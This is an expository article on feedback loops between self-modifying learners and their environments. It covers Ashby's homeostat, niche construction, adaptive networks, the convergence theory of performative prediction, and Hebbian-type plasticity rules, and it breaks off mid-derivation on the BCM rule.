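# Feedback Loops Between Self-Modifying Learning Systems and Their Environments

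## The two-way loop between a learner and its environment

A learning system is one that changes with experience. A neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit drives another; a population of programs shifts as some copy themselves and others die out; a software agent revises the notes it works from. Often the system also changes the environment its experience comes from, though textbook accounts usually treat that source as beyond the system's influence. For example, a service that recommends videos learns from what people click, and people mostly click on what the service has shown them, so tomorrow's training data depend partly on yesterday's recommendations.

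The *learner* is whatever changes with experience, such as a network's weights, a population of programs, or an agent's code and notes. The *environment* is whatever supplies the learner with data or selection pressure and can also be affected by the learner, such as users, a pool of data, shared memory, an opponent, or a folder of files. *Self-modification* is a change that a system's own operation makes to the system. In a *feedback loop*, a change in the learner alters the environment, and the altered environment changes the learner again.

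Write L for the state of the learner, E for the state of the environment, and t for the time step. The loop is then a pair of update rules:

$$L_{t+1} = F(L_t, E_t)$$

$$E_{t+1} = G(E_t, L_t)$$

For the video service, F is the training procedure, which takes the current model and the latest clicks and returns a new model. G is everything that happens among the users. It takes their current habits and the model choosing what they see, and returns next week's habits and clicks.

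In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, G does nothing. A hundred passes over the same million photographs leave the photographs unchanged. When the environment changes only from outside, G runs but does not depend on L. For example, a model that forecasts rain will meet a changing climate, but its forecasts do not alter the rain. Outside drift and a true loop can look identical in a log of inputs, since the data change in both cases, but an intervention can tell them apart. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described the general method in *Design for a Brain* (1952), which is to hold everything else constant, start one variable at two different values, and watch whether a second variable then behaves differently. Here that means running two different learners on copies of the same environment and checking whether the copies diverge.

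Ashby also showed that a feedback loop is easy to miss. He took a case from the naturalist Lloyd Morgan, who gave some ducklings a tin bath each morning and on the sixth morning left it dry. They squatted in it and made washing movements for about ten minutes, as if the sight of the tin alone drove their behavior and the results had no effect on it. The next day they soon gave up, and the day after that they walked up to the dry tin and left. A one-day experiment would have found no feedback. Most physiological experiments of Ashby's time removed feedback on purpose. In Pavlov's, the stimulus makes the dog salivate, but the saliva has no effect on the stimulus. A fixed dataset simplifies the study of a learner in the same way, but it also hides any effect the learner would have on its environment.

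The boundary between a learner and its environment is partly a matter of choice. Ashby's example was a sculptor's chisel, which can be treated as part of the system shaping the marble or as part of the material that the sculptor's nervous system has to control. An agent's notes are similarly ambiguous. They are part of the environment while stored in a file, but become part of the learner once the agent loads them.

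### How deep the change goes

Self-modification comes in three depths. At the shallowest, the weights move and the rule that moves them stays put:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\Delta(w_t, x_t)$$

Here w is the weights, x is the current input, Δ is the direction of change that the rule computes, and η (the learning rate) is the size of the step. At the next level down, experience also changes the rule itself, through either the learning rate or the formula behind Δ. For example, a network may take larger steps when its inputs stop matching its predictions. At the deepest level, the program code or written instructions change, and these may include the part that carries out later changes. A bad edit to the script an agent runs on can therefore leave the agent unable to make useful edits.

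The levels depend somewhat on which variables one includes in the state. If η is included, the enlarged system again follows one fixed rule. Ashby used this to settle an old dispute about whether a machine can be both determinate and capable of spontaneous change. An observer who records every variable sees a single unchanging law, while one who records only some of them sees the system switch from one law to another for no visible reason. The depth of self-modification is therefore best understood as how much of the learning machinery the loop can change.

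### Sign, strength and lock-in

Negative feedback reduces a deviation, while positive feedback increases it. When a room cools, its thermostat turns up the heating, and the room warms again. This is negative feedback. An example of positive feedback is when a few people hear that a shop is running out of rice and stock up, which empties the shelves, and more people see the empty shelves and stock up too.

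A feedback loop is negative if an odd number of its links reverse the direction of change, and positive if an even number do. Ashby counted six links in a gas thermostat: temperature changes the size of a capsule, the capsule moves a lever, the lever moves a tap, the tap alters the flow of gas, the flow alters the flame, and the flame alters the temperature. Installing one part backwards makes the loop positive, and Ashby remarked that the only limit on the temperature is then the melting point of the solder. Stability is therefore a property of the whole circuit, and joining two systems can destabilize stable ones or stabilize unstable ones.

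*Loop gain* is the factor by which a small deviation is multiplied in one trip round the loop. For example, if a microphone is near its own loudspeaker and a click returns at half strength (a gain of 0.5), the click dies away in a few trips, even though the feedback is positive. If the volume is turned up until the gain is 1.1, the click is almost seven times as loud after twenty trips, and listeners hear a howl. In a negative loop the gain is negative, because the deviation comes back in the opposite direction. If the size of the gain exceeds 1, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Delay and noise complicate the conditions for settling, but any analysis starts with the size of the gain.

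*Lock-in* occurs when early chance events lead to an outcome that the loop then reinforces, making it last. For example, the first few people to cross a new lawn flatten some of the grass. The flattened strip is easier to walk on, so later walkers use it, and after a month it has become a path that could just as easily have formed three metres to the left.

### Ashby's homeostat

The sign of the loop is not a useful idea in a system with many connections. Four parts that all act on one another contain twenty interlaced circuits, some positive and some negative. Ashby wrote privately in *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1948) that "negative feedback" is "just too simple to be worth anything". He wanted a machine that would reach a stable arrangement without anyone working out the signs beforehand. The British Library (2016) traces the project in his notebooks to an entry of 19 November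 1946, and describes a bulky device made of military surplus parts. The index to the 1948 journal contains the entry "Homeostat works".

The homeostat has four units. Each has a magnet on a pivot, and the magnet's angle from centre is the quantity to keep small. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the wire's voltage changes as the magnet swings. A valve turns that voltage into a current roughly proportional to the angle. The current runs to the other three units, where it passes through coils that twist their magnets, and each of those units sends current back in the same way. Each incoming current passes through a commutator, which sets its direction, and a potentiometer, which sets how much of it reaches the coil. Together these set the sign and strength of a connection, much as a weight does in a neural network.

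When someone sets the machine by hand and switches it on, the magnets either move to the centre and return there whenever they are pushed, or swing away from it faster and faster.

Ashby then transferred the settings to four stepping switches of 25 positions each, which gives 390,625 combinations. He filled the switches with values from a published table of random numbers, so the wiring followed no plan. When a magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, a relay closes and the switch keeps stepping to new positions until the magnet comes back inside the limit. The machine's whole learning procedure is to keep its present wiring while the magnets stay within bounds and otherwise try another. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*.

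In one trial, Ashby joined two units of the machine, controlling the connection from the first to the second by hand and leaving the return connection to a switch. When he reversed his connection, both magnets moved past the limit. The switch stepped once and happened to land on a setting that reversed the return connection too, which made the feedback around the whole circuit negative again. When he reversed his connection a second time, the switch had to step three times before the machine recovered. Ashby interpreted the first unit as an organism and his own interference as an experimenter moving the food to the other arm of a maze.

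Another test showed how closely the machine's settings depended on its surroundings. Ashby linked two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they could only move together, a constraint nobody had considered when the machine was built. The system became unstable and stepped through new settings until it steadied. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

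Time's *The Thinking Machine*, reported from the laboratory of a mental hospital near Gloucester, says Ashby held that the device "really thinks", at least in the sense of taking action on its own. The machine demonstrates something narrower. It is shallow by the measure of depth set out above, since its connections change but the relay and its 45-degree limit never do. It keeps the first wiring that survives, good or mediocre, and has no store of settings that worked before. Ashby pointed out that an ordinary system of a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, while an ultrastable one needs only about six things specified. This makes it simpler to design, but it has to find a stable setting by trial and error. If one random setting in a hundred is stable, it will need about a hundred attempts, and Ashby observed that stability gets rarer as the number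 of interacting variables grows. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) reports simulations in which the same architecture keeps a moving robot within range of a light.

### Niche construction

The homeostat's surroundings were other magnets and an operator's hand, whereas biologists arrived at the loop by studying living things that rebuild the places they live in. The Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin argued that organisms make some of the conditions they adapt to. He and Richard Levins expressed this as coupled differential equations, one for the organism and one for the environment, each containing the other's variable. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* concludes that a good fit between the two can arise either because selection changes the organism to suit the environment or because the organism changes the environment to suit itself. For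 example, a lizard that moves to a warmer spot reduces the selection on its descendants for cold tolerance.

John Odling-Smee named this process *niche construction*. In *An introduction to niche construction theory*, Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) define it as organisms modifying their own and each other's evolutionary niches. They set out three criteria: the organism must significantly alter its environment, the alteration must affect selection on some population, and some population must evolve in response. The first two are enough to establish niche construction, while evolution by niche construction also requires the third. A beaver dam changes the selection on many beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease. It can also outlast the animals that built it, so later beavers can inherit the pond as well as their genes. In the best-studied case, human dairy farming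 created the selection that spread gene variants for digesting milk sugar in adulthood.

The third test is hard to meet. Laland and colleagues concede that for many standard examples, including nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that the building influenced the evolution of the builder or of any other species. Without that evidence, the two effects have not been shown to form a loop. In mathematical models, a complete loop can produce time lags, momentum, cycles, and equilibria that appear or vanish. Some of these results can be tested in populations of evolving programs.

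Biologists disagree about how much of this is new. In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues (2014), one advocate and a team of sceptics, debate whether niche construction should count as an evolutionary process alongside natural selection. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because the sceptics reserve the term "evolutionary process" for processes that change gene frequencies directly. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, raise a more substantial objection. They accept that organism and environment may affect each other, but argue that only the organism changes in a particular direction, towards higher fitness, so a river does not adapt to beavers. This objection holds against any claim that the two sides adapt to each other, but not against the two update rules, which require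 only that each side affect the other. It does identify a real difference among loops, since some environments, such as an opponent in a game, have a score to improve and others, such as a pool of data, do not. There is little dispute that the feedback exists. *Through Time and Across Traits* notes that both camps accept that selection on a niche-constructing lineage depends partly on what that lineage did in the past.

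### Adaptive networks

Physicists arrived at a similar structure by studying networks, after years of working on its two halves separately. Sayama, Pestov and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Complex Systems with Adaptive Networks*, call these halves dynamics *on* networks, where the nodes change state and the links stay fixed, and dynamics *of* networks, where the links change. Gross and Blasius (2007), in *Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks*, reviewed work that joined the two in *adaptive networks*, where the states of the nodes change the links and the links change the states. Their first example is a road network, in which the layout determines where traffic jams form and regular jams lead to new roads. They also include the training of an artificial neural network, in which the activity of the nodes changes the connection strengths, which then determine the activity on the next trial.

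Their review centres on a simple model by Stefan Bornholdt and Thimo Rohlf, in which each node of a network is either on or off. A node switches on when the signals from its neighbours exceed a threshold. The simulation runs until the network falls into a repeating pattern. Then the program picks one node at random and tracks its state through a full cycle. If the node changed state, it loses a link; if it stayed frozen, it gains one. The procedure then repeats.

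Whatever the starting wiring, the average number of links per node, K, approaches a level that depends on the number of nodes N:

$$K = 2 + 12.4\,N^{-0.47}$$

That works out at about 3.4 for a hundred nodes and 2.2 for ten thousand, and it approaches 2 as the network grows. In large networks, nearly every node is frozen when the average connectivity is below 2, so the rule adds links. Above 2, nearly every node is active, so the rule removes them. (One sentence in the review swaps the two cases, but the rule balances only this way round.) The result is negative feedback that nobody explicitly built in. No node has access to the network's average connectivity, but each node's own activity carries information about it, so a purely local rule can regulate the whole network.

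Sayama and colleagues describe other adaptive network models in which people prefer contacts who share their opinions, and the population ends either in consensus or in two camps with no links between them. They also cite modelling work in which vaccination controls an epidemic significantly better when people change their contacts during the epidemic than when the network is fixed. These results come from models, so they show what such a loop can do but not how often it does so in real populations.

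Learning machines close the circuit through quite different channels, and the channel largely determines what an experimenter can measure or cut.

| Loop | Learner | Environment | How the learner changes the environment | How the environment changes the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that alter their weights while running | Weights, sometimes the learning rule too | The stream of inputs and the task | Outputs and actions affect which inputs come next | Inputs drive activity, and activity drives weight change |
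| Learners that select their data | A model's weights | Users, or a pool of examples | Choices determine what people see or which examples get labels | The resulting clicks or labels become training data |
| Models trained on model output | Successive generative models | A shared pool of text or images | Each model's output enters the pool | The next model trains on the pool |
| Evolving programs | A population of programs | Shared memory and resources | Programs write to memory and use up resources | The altered surroundings determine which programs copy themselves |
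| Coevolving opponents and tasks | A population or a player | Opponents, or a generator of tasks | Its successes change which opponents or tasks survive | New opponents or tasks change what wins |
| Agents that edit their code | The agent's program | Files, stored versions and test tasks | The agent writes new versions into the files | Test scores determine which version runs next |
| Agents that read back their notes | The agent with its loaded notes | Stored files, memories and tools | The agent writes to them during a session | Later sessions load what it wrote |

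## When the loop settles, oscillates or runs away

One of the simplest learners that can disturb its own data is one that estimates an average. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, used such a learner as a test case. It publishes an estimate, the publication shifts the true average, and the next estimate comes from the shifted data. For example, a magazine might print the typical price of a second-hand bicycle, and sellers might look it up before setting their own prices. Suppose the average is 10 when the printed figure is 0, and each extra unit in the printed figure moves it by e. Ignoring random noise, the estimates follow the rule

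$$x_{t+1} = 10 + e\,x_t$$

Every estimate is exactly right for the data it came from, so the learner never makes a mistake in the ordinary sense. The long run depends entirely on e. Starting from an estimate of 0:

| e | Successive estimates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at 6.67, with shrinking swings |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.68 | Grows without limit |
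| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.88 | Swings grow without limit |

To see why, look for an estimate x* that retraining leaves unchanged. Solving x* = 10 + ex* gives x* = 10/(1 − e), and subtracting this from both sides of the rule gives

$$x_{t+1} - x^* = e\,(x_t - x^*)$$

The loop gain is therefore e. When e is 0.5, the distance from x* halves at each step, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5. When e is −1.2, x* is about 4.55, and the estimate jumps from one side of x* to the other, with the distance growing by a fifth each time.

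The usual name for x*, *stable point*, is slightly misleading, because it means only that retraining leaves x* unchanged. At e = 1.2 the stable point is −50, which makes no sense as a price but is valid arithmetically. A learner that started exactly there would stay, while one that started at −49.9 would move away, slowly at first and then faster. At e = 1 there is no stable point, and the estimate rises by 10 with each retraining. Real prices would not grow without limit, because buyers can pay only so much. A gain above 1 means that the system will leave the neighbourhood of the stable point, but it does not determine where the system will end up.

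### Late corrections and slow responses

Suppose someone is adjusting a shower, and x is how far the water is from a comfortable temperature. At each step the bather corrects by k times the deviation:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_t = (1-k)\,x_t$$

The deviation shrinks if k is between 0 and 2, because 1 − k then lies between −1 and 1. At k = 1.2 the bather overcorrects, but a deviation of 1 still becomes −0.2, then 0.04, then −0.008.

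Now suppose the pipe is long, and the bather feels water that left the tap one step earlier:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}$$

With the same k = 1.2 and two initial readings of 1, the deviations are −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, 1.29, −1.01 and −2.55. The overshoot starts to grow at the second correction, when the water at the tap is already slightly too far the other way but the bather still feels the old deviation of 1 and turns the tap further in the same direction.

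To find the limit on k, try a solution of the form x = r^t. Substituting it into the rule gives

$$r^2 - r + k = 0$$

The two roots add up to 1 and multiply to k. For k between 0 and ¼, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the deviation dies away without overshooting in the long run. Above ¼ they are complex conjugates, so the deviation oscillates. Conjugates have the same size, so each root has size √k, and the swings shrink when k is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. At k = 1.2 they grow by about 9.5% per step, and at exactly k = 1 the deviations repeat 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. One step of delay has halved the stability limit on k from 2 to 1. For a delay of d steps the limit is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is about 0.62 for two steps and 0.45 for three.

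Delay does less harm when each update replaces the old value instead of adding to it. If the bicycle sellers respond to last month's magazine instead of this month's, the rule becomes 10 + e times the estimate before last. The estimates then form two separate, alternating sequences, and each still settles if e is between −1 and 1. The shower is harder to control because the bather keeps adding corrections before the earlier ones have shown their effect.

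A slow response is different again from a late one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on predictions that affect what they predict, describe environments in which a fraction λ of the population stays as it was at each step and the rest responds to the latest model. If λ is one half in the bicycle market, and the magazine updates its estimate at every step, the loop gain becomes

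$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,e$$

When a sluggish environment makes the effective gain the average of 1 and the original gain, a gain of −1.2 becomes −0.1, and the growing swings disappear almost at once. A gain of 1.2 falls only to 1.1. Sluggishness can therefore cure overshooting, but it can only slow a runaway loop, because the average of 1 and a number above 1 is still above 1.

### Predictions that change what they predict

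Economists argued about such loops before machine learning existed. The review *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the argument to Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that invalidated it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. On a square plot of outcome against forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

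This proves that a self-consistent forecast exists but does not show how to reach it. The line for e = −1.2 crosses the diagonal at 4.55, but retraining moves the forecast away from that point.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem into machine learning, where a model may have many parameters and the data are a whole distribution. In its main example, a bank trains a model to predict which borrowers will default, and applicants change their finances to get a better score. The paper introduces a *distribution map*, written 𝒟(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever the bank deployed before, so the environment's next state depends on the learner and not on its own past.

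*Repeated risk minimisation* is an idealised version of routine retraining. The bank deploys a model, waits for the data to shift, and then finds the model with the lowest average loss ℓ on the new data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

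$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The quantity ε is the *sensitivity* of the environment. If two models have parameters a distance d apart, the data distributions that result from deploying each one must be at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the bicycle market, ε is the absolute value of e.

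The quantity γ measures the *strong convexity* of the loss. The loss must be bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least γ everywhere, so that the slope at a distance r from the bottom is at least γr. The larger γ is, the less the bottom can move when a change in the data tilts the bowl slightly.

*Smoothness*, β, is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. A similar limit applies to changes in the parameters. For the ordinary squared loss in the bicycle example, β and γ are equal, so the condition reduces to ε < 1.

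### Why retraining converges

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, that are a distance d apart. Retraining on each model's data produces new models, R(θ) and R(φ). The sensitivity condition ensures that the two sets of data differ by at most εd.

R(φ) is at the bottom of the bowl for φ's data, so the average slope there is zero. Now keep that model fixed and replace φ's data with θ's. By smoothness, the slope changes by at most β for each unit that the data moved, so it is now at most βεd. But the bottom of the bowl for θ's data is at R(θ), and strong convexity says that the slope at R(φ) is at least γ times the distance between the two retrained models. Combining the two bounds gives

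$$\|R(\theta)-R(\varphi)\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\varphi\|$$

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining any two models brings them closer together. Repeated retraining therefore converges to the same point from every starting model, so the theorem rules out lock-in. Each retraining multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ, which makes εβ/γ an upper limit on the loop gain. At 0.5, ten retrainings cut the distance at least a thousandfold, and at 0.9 the same reduction may take 66.

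### How sharp the threshold is

A simple problem reaches the limit exactly. Suppose the outcome z is always 1 + εθ, and the loss is

$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\beta z\theta + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$$

Retraining then sends θ to (β/γ)(1 + εθ), so the loop gain is exactly εβ/γ. No proof that relies only on ε, β and γ can guarantee convergence above the threshold, because this problem is a counterexample.

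Smaller training steps might seem a way round this. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that gradient descent, which moves the model a little after each deployment instead of refitting it fully, converges under a stricter condition. As the steps become very small, that condition approaches ε < γ/(β + γ), which left open whether gradient descent really needed a less sensitive environment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that it converges for every ε below γ/β, given a suitable step size, and that above γ/β it can fail at any step size. In the problem above, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the stable point by

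$$1 - \eta(\gamma - \varepsilon\beta)$$

When ε is above γ/β, the bracket is negative and the multiplier exceeds 1 no matter how small η is. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that the theorem's convergence rate is also tight, because on some problems full retraining closes the gap no faster than by a factor of εβ/γ per round.

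Retraining can also fail to settle when the other conditions are not met. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a straight-line loss, βyθ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is εθ. A straight line has no minimum inside that range, so retraining always jumps to one end, and the model alternates between 1 and −1 even if the environment barely reacts. In another example, the environment reacts abruptly, with an outcome of 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0, and in this case no stable point exists.

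The threshold is sharp only in the worst case, though, and many loops settle even when they are well above it. The bicycle market with e = −1.2, for example, settles if the magazine moves only halfway to each new average, because the gain is then −0.1. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated the bank, using real financial records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, and ε set how far they moved them. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large, although only ε = 0.01 among the tested values met the theorem's condition. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran the same simulator at ε = 100, thousands of times its threshold of about 0.011, and still found the stable point by retraining until the model stopped changing. The theorem is therefore much more useful for showing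 that a loop is safe than for predicting when one will run away.

### A stable point can be a bad one

A *stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces. An *optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data that its own deployment would produce. These are different because deploying a different model changes the data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version with numbers chosen for simplicity, the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. (When a visible feature shows that the coin favours tails, the same probabilities apply to tails instead.) The stable forecast is 0.75, which is also the true chance. The optimal forecast is 0.833, although the true chance is then 0.767. This overconfident forecast has a slightly lower average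 squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because it makes the coin more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that this distance can be too large to mean anything, and that the only stable point can be the worst choice available. Their example has a loss of −βθz + (γ/2)θ² and an outcome z = εθ, which gives a loss after deployment of

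$$\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{2}-\varepsilon\beta\right)\theta^2$$

If ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining converges to θ = 0. But the expression in brackets is negative, so the loss is highest at θ = 0.

For example, let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −8 to 8. If θ starts at 8, the outcome z is 6, and the best model for that outcome is θ = 6. Further retraining gives 4.5, then 3.375, and so on towards 0. The loss after each deployment rises from −16 to −9 to −5.06 and approaches 0. (Lower is better, and only the differences matter.) Each retraining picks the best θ for the current data, but it treats z as fixed. Reducing θ also reduces z, and the large z had kept the loss low. The gap between the loss that retraining approaches and the lowest possible loss grows without limit as the range of θ widens.

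A stable point can also be optimal. In a traffic example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, forecasting a long trip deters some drivers from the route, which shortens the trip. Say the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain adds 10, and each minute of forecast delay deters enough drivers to save a quarter of a minute. The stable forecast for a rainy day is 38 minutes. The trip then takes exactly 38 minutes, so no forecast could be more accurate.

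The data collected at a stable point cannot show which kind of point it is. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because nothing in the data contradicts the model. Finding an optimal model requires information about how the environment would respond to models that nobody has deployed yet. Miller and colleagues propose estimating that response first, then using the estimate to choose a model. They also show that below half the threshold, γ/2β, the loss after deployment is guaranteed to be bowl-shaped, provided that the distribution map satisfies a condition on how data from different models combine. A search that makes small improvements will then find the optimum.

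Optimality has its own problem because a model can achieve a low loss by changing people instead of learning about them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes *steering* and *learning*. The overconfident coin forecast is an example of steering, and so would be a video service that made its users' tastes narrower and easier to predict. The loss does not measure whether the users are better off.

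### What damping costs

Since the threshold is γ/β, making the loss bowl steeper can stabilize a loop. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty on large parameters when the loss is not strongly convex. In the bicycle market with e = 1.2, a penalty half as steep as the squared loss reduces the gain to 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, and the estimates settle at 33.3 instead of running away. But the average price is then 50, so the magazine's estimate stays too low.

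Khorsandi and colleagues instead train each model on a mixture of datasets from earlier deployments, which does not move the stable points. In a related framework that measures the shift in the data differently, they proved that averaging the last two datasets raises the limit on their version of the gain from 1 to about 1.155, an improvement they call modest. In the bicycle market with e = −1.2, averaging two rounds gives estimates of 10, 4, 1.6, 6.64 and 5.06, which then approach 4.55. The estimates settle for any e between −2 and 1, so averaging two rounds can settle large swings but does not help with growth in one direction.

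Deployment timing also matters. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared a learner that deploys an update after every example with one that collects more and more examples between deployments. Both converge below the threshold. In their experiments, deploying after every example worked better when the environment reacted weakly, and waiting worked better when it reacted strongly. Waiting also disturbs people less often but requires more data.

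### Beyond the basic theorem

Later work relaxes many of the original assumptions. In one line of research surveyed by Kehrenberg and colleagues, the environment has memory, so stability requires both a distribution that has stopped moving under the current model and a model that is best for that distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list convergence results for several learners that share a population, for reinforcement learning, and for generative models that train on their own output. Retraining these generative models converges if the generated share of the data is small enough, a condition that bears on model collapse. Opponents that adapt to pursue their own goals need a separate analysis, because the two sides can keep adapting to each other in cycles.

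Much more has been proved about these loops than measured. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Recording one is hard because each deployment reveals the data for only one model, people may take years to adjust to that model, and testing bad models on them could be unethical. Most experiments instead take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people react. A few studies have real data from settings where a prediction changes only the outcome, as when a school gives extra help to students whom a model has flagged as unlikely to graduate.

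Deep networks violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Their loss is not strongly convex, because a strongly convex loss has only one minimum and a network generally has more than one best set of weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, gives different weights that compute the same function. Training also stops at weights that depend on the random starting point, so retraining on identical data can return a different model. Finally, a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the predictions, so it is hard to establish a useful value of ε.

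Khorsandi and colleagues' framework avoids part of this problem by requiring strong convexity in the predictions instead of the weights. Squared error meets this requirement for any network. But their theorem also requires the set of possible models to contain every average of two of its members, and a single network of the same size usually can't compute the average of two networks' predictions.

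The theorem cannot be used to prove that loops involving deep networks settle, but this does not imply that they run away. The two-learner test that detects a loop can also measure its gain. Two slightly different models each retrain on their own population's data, and the test compares their predictions before and after to see whether they have moved closer together or further apart. The test needs enough repetitions to separate the loop's effect from the randomness of training, and it measures the gain only near the models tested.

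## Networks that change their own weights as they run

A bank's credit model stays fixed between retrainings. Some networks instead adjust their weights with every input, often without anyone marking their answers right or wrong. This creates a second feedback loop, inside the network, because the weights determine the network's activity and the activity determines how the weights change. This inner loop can become unstable even if the environment never reacts to the network.

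### Hebb's rule

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. Parisi, Kemker and colleagues (2018), in *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks*, give the simplest version as an equation:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,y$$

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, w is the strength of the connection and η is the learning rate. Suppose that this connection is the receiving neuron's only input, so that y = wx. Substituting this into the rule gives

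$$w_{t+1} = (1 + \eta x^2)\,w_t$$

The multiplier is the loop gain, and it is above 1 for any nonzero input. At ηx² = 0.1, the weight doubles in about seven steps and is 117 times its original size after fifty. A lower learning rate only delays this growth; at ηx² = 0.01, doubling takes about 70 steps. The input is the same at every step, so the environment plays no part in the growth.

Hebb's rule also has trouble storing specific memories. Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli (2017), in *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity*, point out that Hebbian learning alone would eventually wire all the neurons in a recurrent circuit together. A memory needs competition, in which some connections strengthen at the expense of others. Capping each weight stops the runaway growth but doesn't create competition, because every connection in regular use can still reach the cap.

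Simple decay does not work either. If each connection also loses a fixed fraction δ of its strength per step, the gain becomes 1 + ηx² − δ. The weight grows without limit when δ is below ηx² and fades to zero when δ is above it. The weight can settle at a useful value only if a limiting term increases faster than the growth term as the weight gets larger.

### Rules that stop the growth

Oja's rule, named after the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja, has a brake of this kind:

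$$\Delta w = \eta\,(xy - y^2 w)$$

With y = wx, this becomes

$$\Delta w = \eta x^2\,w\,(1 - w^2)$$

Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 both move toward 1, where the weight stops changing, and a negative weight settles at −1. Near w = 1, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − 2ηx², so a step removes a fifth of it when ηx² = 0.1. Zenke and Gerstner (2017) explain in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales* that the growth-limiting term always catches up because it depends on the square of the output.

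The brake also makes a neuron's inputs compete, because it acts on all the connections into the neuron, including those that carry no signal at that moment. Inputs that are rarely active at the same time as the neuron therefore lose strength. With a small learning rate, the squares of the weights eventually sum to 1, and the neuron responds most to the direction in which its inputs vary most, the first principal component.

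The BCM rule, named after Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro, changes the direction of learning instead. A connection strengthens when the receiving neuron's activity is above a threshold θ, and weakens when it is below:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,y\,(y - \theta)$$

The threshold θ changes with the neuron's average activity ȳ. If the target activity is 1, a standard choice is θ = ȳ². If a neuron's activity stays at 2, its threshold rises to 4 and its connections weaken. If its activity stays at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the connections strengthen. Squaring the average matters because if θ were equal to ȳ, any steady level of activity would match its own threshold, and nothing would pull the neuron back to 1.

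Real neurons also regulate their own activity, which biologists call *homeostatic plasticity*. In a classic experiment that Zenke and Gerstner describe, researchers changed the chemical conditions around cultured neurons, and the neurons' firing rates changed, then returned to their usual level over 24 hours. Neurons do this partly by *synaptic scaling*, in which a neuron multiplies the strength of all its incoming connections by the same factor, such as 0.78. Since this preserves the ratios between the connections, the neuron can lower its total activity without erasing what it has learned.

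### How fast the brake must be

A neuron needs time to measure its average activity, and the growth continues in the meantime. The BCM rule shows how much delay is tolerable. Let the input be constant at 1, and let a and b be small deviations of the weight and the average activity from their target of 1. Then

$$\tau_w\,\frac{da}{dt} = a - 2b \qquad\qquad \tau_c\,\frac{db}{dt} = a - b$$

where τ_w is the timescale of weight change and τ_c is the time over which the neuron averages its activity. In the first equation, a is the Hebbian growth and −2b is the effect of the sliding threshold. Once the average has caught up with the weight, b equals a and the two terms add up to −a, which shrinks the deviation. But while b is still near zero, the deviation grows.

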